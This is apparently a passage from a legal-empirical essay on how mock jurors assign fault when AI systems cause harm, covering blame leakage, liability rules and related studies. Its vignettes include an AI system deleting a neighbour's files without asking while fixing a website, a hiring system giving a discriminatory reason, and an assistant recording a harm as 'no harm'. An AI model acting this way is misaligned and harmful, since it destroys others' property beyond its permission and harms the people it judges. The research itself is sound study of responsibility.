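- *Weight-loss plan.* A man passes on an AI system's diet plan, with its warning about kidney conditions, and adds his own advice to fast. His friend, who has a kidney condition, ignores the warning, fasts and ends up in hospital.
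- *Leaked manuscript.* An editor uploads a novelist's unpublished book to an AI system instead of reading it. The company trains the system on the upload, strangers retrieve long excerpts, and the publisher cancels the contract.
- *Data loss.* A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website. It deletes old files to make room without asking, and most of them belong to the neighbour who shares the server.

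Before they began, the participants had to learn a simplified legal test of fault, which covered carelessness, causation and foreseeability.

The experiment had three phases. In the first, the jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In the second, they learned that the AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and divided the 100% among the other three. In the third, they learned some rules about damages and divided the fault again, while a calculator showed what each answer would cost the parties.

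In the first phase, 69 of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks on both stories (36%) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. Jurors did so in about 40% of the records for the leaked manuscript and 37% for the data loss, but in 16% for the kidnapping and under 10% for the diet. The researchers had made sure that the company's product did not cause the harm in the kidnapping and diet stories.

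The jurors gave different reasons for how they assigned fault. One gave the system 65% of the fault for the lost data because it hadn't checked with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave the system a smaller share for the leaked manuscript because they thought the deployer was responsible for teaching it not to reveal confidential text. Jurors who thought the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel were hardly more likely than others to blame the system in the story.

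### How to measure a leak

When the AI system was no longer on the list, jurors often assigned its share of the blame to the victim or the user, which Nguyen and colleagues call "blame leakage". Whether a juror's answer counts as a leak depends on where that share should have gone, and the researchers use two benchmarks to judge this.

The absolute benchmark gives the deployer the AI system's entire share and leaves everyone else's unchanged. If the AI system had a share of *a* and the deployer's share then rises by *d* points, absolute leakage is *a* − *d*. The proportional benchmark multiplies the old share of each of the three remaining parties by 100/(100 − *a*), so that the shares add up to 100 again and stay in the same ratio. Proportional leakage is how far the deployer's new share falls below the proportional benchmark.

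In the first phase, jurors P167, P099 and P033 gave identical answers about the leaked manuscript, assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. The absolute benchmark for the second phase is therefore 10% for the victim, 55% for the deployer and 35% for the user. The proportional benchmark is about 12%, 47% and 41%. The table shows the jurors' actual second-phase answers and what the novelist could collect from the company if the editor had no money.

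| | P167 | P099 | P033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares (victim / deployer / user) | 10 / 55 / 35 | 12 / 47 / 41 | 25 / 30 / 45 |
| Absolute leakage, in points | 0 | 8 | 25 |
| Proportional leakage, in points | −8 | 0 | 17 |
| Company pays only its own share | $55,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| Company also covers the editor's share | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |

P167 moved all of the machine's fault to the company. P099 scaled up everyone's share, so that answer counts as a leak only by the absolute benchmark. P033's answer counts as a leak by both benchmarks, because it lowered the company's share from 40% to 30% although the facts had not changed.

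Ninety-seven records, about a quarter of the total, blamed the AI system. Of these, 71 (73%) showed absolute leakage. The fault went to the user alone in 31 of them, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. The researchers could calculate proportional leakage for 95 of the 97 records and found it in 26 (27%). They ignored very small differences, which might come from rounding.

The absolute benchmark assumes that the company should bear the machine's whole share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues offer two arguments for this assumption without committing to it. The first is that an employer has to bear an employee's whole share. In one Pennsylvania case, the jury put 19% of the fault on the employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%. The second argument treats the AI system as a product, whose maker can insure against the injuries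 it causes and spread the cost among its customers. The proportional benchmark follows what American courts commonly do when one of several wrongdoers can't pay.

The smaller figure is better evidence that jurors changed their minds about people. P099 may have thought the novelist just as careless as before, and raised the number from 10 to 12 only because the numbers had to total 100. Even the 27% may be partly noise, because some people change their answers when asked again, and the experiment had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI system still on the list.

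Still, a leak of blame costs the victim money whether or not the juror meant anything by it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the way the nearest human operator absorbs blame for an automated system, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. California's statute would not prevent this, because it stops companies from blaming the machine but not from blaming the user. A juror who cannot assign the machine its share of the blame may be ready to agree with them.

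### The proposed exception

Nguyen and colleagues propose that legislators make an exception for generative AI by applying joint and several liability. If two or more parties deploy or use the AI without reasonable care and unintentionally cause a single harm that can't be divided, the victim would be able to collect the full award from any one of them. This rule would move the novelist from the table's fourth row to its last. With a juror like P033, the company would pay $75,000 instead of $30,000 and could then try to recover the editor's share from the editor.

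Such exceptions exist elsewhere. Nevada and Oregon normally make careless defendants pay only their own shares of the damages, but keep joint liability for toxic spills. The European directive applies joint liability to companies that are liable for the same defective product. California already makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, though not for pain and suffering.

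The exception would not help when fault shifts to the victim, because the victim's share comes off the award first. Even with the exception, P033's novelist would collect $15,000 less than P167's. The exception could also be hard on a small developer that was 5% at fault but was the only defendant with money. The researchers accept this drawback because they think the rule would push companies to prevent and insure against harm.

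Jurors might also invent fault. If being even 1% at fault makes a company liable for everything, a sympathetic juror might assign it 1% so that the victim gets paid. The third phase of the experiment tested this, along with three other rules under which a small change in the percentages greatly changes the amount owed. In 58 records, jurors had found the company entirely free of fault before they learned about joint liability. After learning about it, they assigned the company a share in only two of those records.

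Across all four rules, jurors crossed the threshold in 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who learned only rules without such a threshold. None of the rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. With all four combined, answers that favoured the victim became about 4 percentage points more common.

None of the jurors who did cross a threshold gave the money as their reason. One raised the company's share for the leaked manuscript from 10% to 51%, where the company would have to cover the editor's share too. This juror now supposed that the company had led the editor to believe the book would be safe, which had no basis in the story. Another lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49%, which saved the victim's claim, and gave the same explanation as before.

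This is fairly reassuring, but a real trial would test jurors harder. Nguyen and colleagues didn't tell the jurors who could afford to pay, because courts usually exclude such evidence. Real jurors can often guess that an editor doesn't have $100,000 and that an AI company does. They also deliberate together, so one juror's convenient new argument might persuade the rest.

### Does blaming the machine spare the developer?

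Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found in *Blaming Humans and Machines* that an AI system and the people around it do not compete for blame when participants can blame each party separately, although the second phase may suggest that they do. They asked 1,153 people to rate, from 0 to 6, how much they blamed an AI system, its developer and the company or hospital using it when the system turned down a job applicant or gave an emergency patient low priority. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

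Participants who explained their rating by treating the machine as something one can blame rated its developer about a third of a point higher than others did. Those who dismissed the idea of blaming software tended to blame the developer slightly less. The researchers suggest that some people don't really separate the developer from the machine, and that others see the developer as a supervisor who answers for a subordinate. The difference is small and doesn't show that blaming the machine makes people blame the developer. But it counts against the fear that any blame placed on a machine is taken away from its developer.

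Some participants read that the system had given a discriminatory reason, such as that the applicant was a woman. This made them blame developers considerably more and users somewhat more, but barely changed how much they blamed the system. When a person rejects someone for being a woman, the reason is usually a large part of what we blame them for. These participants seem to have taken the system's reason as evidence about the people who built it.

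Participants also rated how responsible each party was for making sure the decision was correct. In the hiring study, the developer and the company using the system averaged about 4, while the system averaged 2.7. The discriminatory reason made no significant difference to these ratings. So people can blame a machine for what it did and still expect humans to make sure its decisions are right.

People can be willing to ascribe a guilty mind to a machine. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 people about Jarvis, who spreads a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions of the story, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, either knew about the pollution or didn't, and people nearby either fell ill or were saved by a rainy season. Participants thought the robot knew about and wanted the pollution about as much as the person or the company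 did, even when they could choose a more cautious description, such as that the robot "had information". They also judged the robot's action to be about as wrong as the person's or the company's.

But when people fell ill, they blamed the robot less than the others. They even tended to blame it less than when the rain prevented any harm, although real harm usually increases blame or leaves it unchanged. Stuart and Kneer suspect that when there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible. If so, ordinary people fill Matthias's gap themselves. But the researchers had not predicted this result, and they asked only about Jarvis, so the experiment can't show whether participants blamed the robot's owner instead.

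### Accidents and moral misjudgements

These experiments provide little evidence about moral misclassification, because most of their stories are about accidents. In the mock jury's stories, the AI system never recognised a harm and judged it acceptable. It warned about kidney conditions, cloned a voice on request and repeated a text it had memorised. It deleted the neighbour's files because it wrongly assumed nobody needed them, which is a factual misclassification.

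The robot that knew about the pollution comes closer, but it's unclear from the story whether the robot thought the pollution was permissible or had no rule about it. The discriminatory hospital system is also ambiguous. It may have given a woman with signs of a heart attack low priority because it made a factual mistake, calculating that women rarely have heart attacks, or because it made a moral mistake, giving less weight to a woman's life.

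An experiment on moral misjudgement would have to keep the harm constant and vary the kind of error. In both versions of the benefits case, the woman goes to hospital with hypothermia. In one, the assistant misreads the file and records that the landlord pays for the heating. In the other, it records that the flat will be cold but enters "no harm".

The experiment would also have to vary the source of the error, as the experiments on JoJo varied his upbringing. The assistant might have learned the error from old case files, from a reward for closing files quickly, or from a written rule. For each source, a tester might or might not have warned the developer before the release. Two kinds of error, three sources, and a warning or no warning make twelve versions. Lima and colleagues calculated that they needed 67 people per group to detect a medium-sized difference, so twelve groups would require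 804 participants.

Those participants should rate the assistant, the developer and the agency separately before they assign percentages, because percentages that must add up to 100 can create the appearance of a trade-off. They should also say who has to get the heating back on and who has to change the assistant's standard. The most informative comparison would be between the versions with and without the tester's warning, which makes the developer's conduct worse but changes nothing about the assistant. If participants blamed the assistant less when the warning was included, they would be treating blame as a fixed sum.
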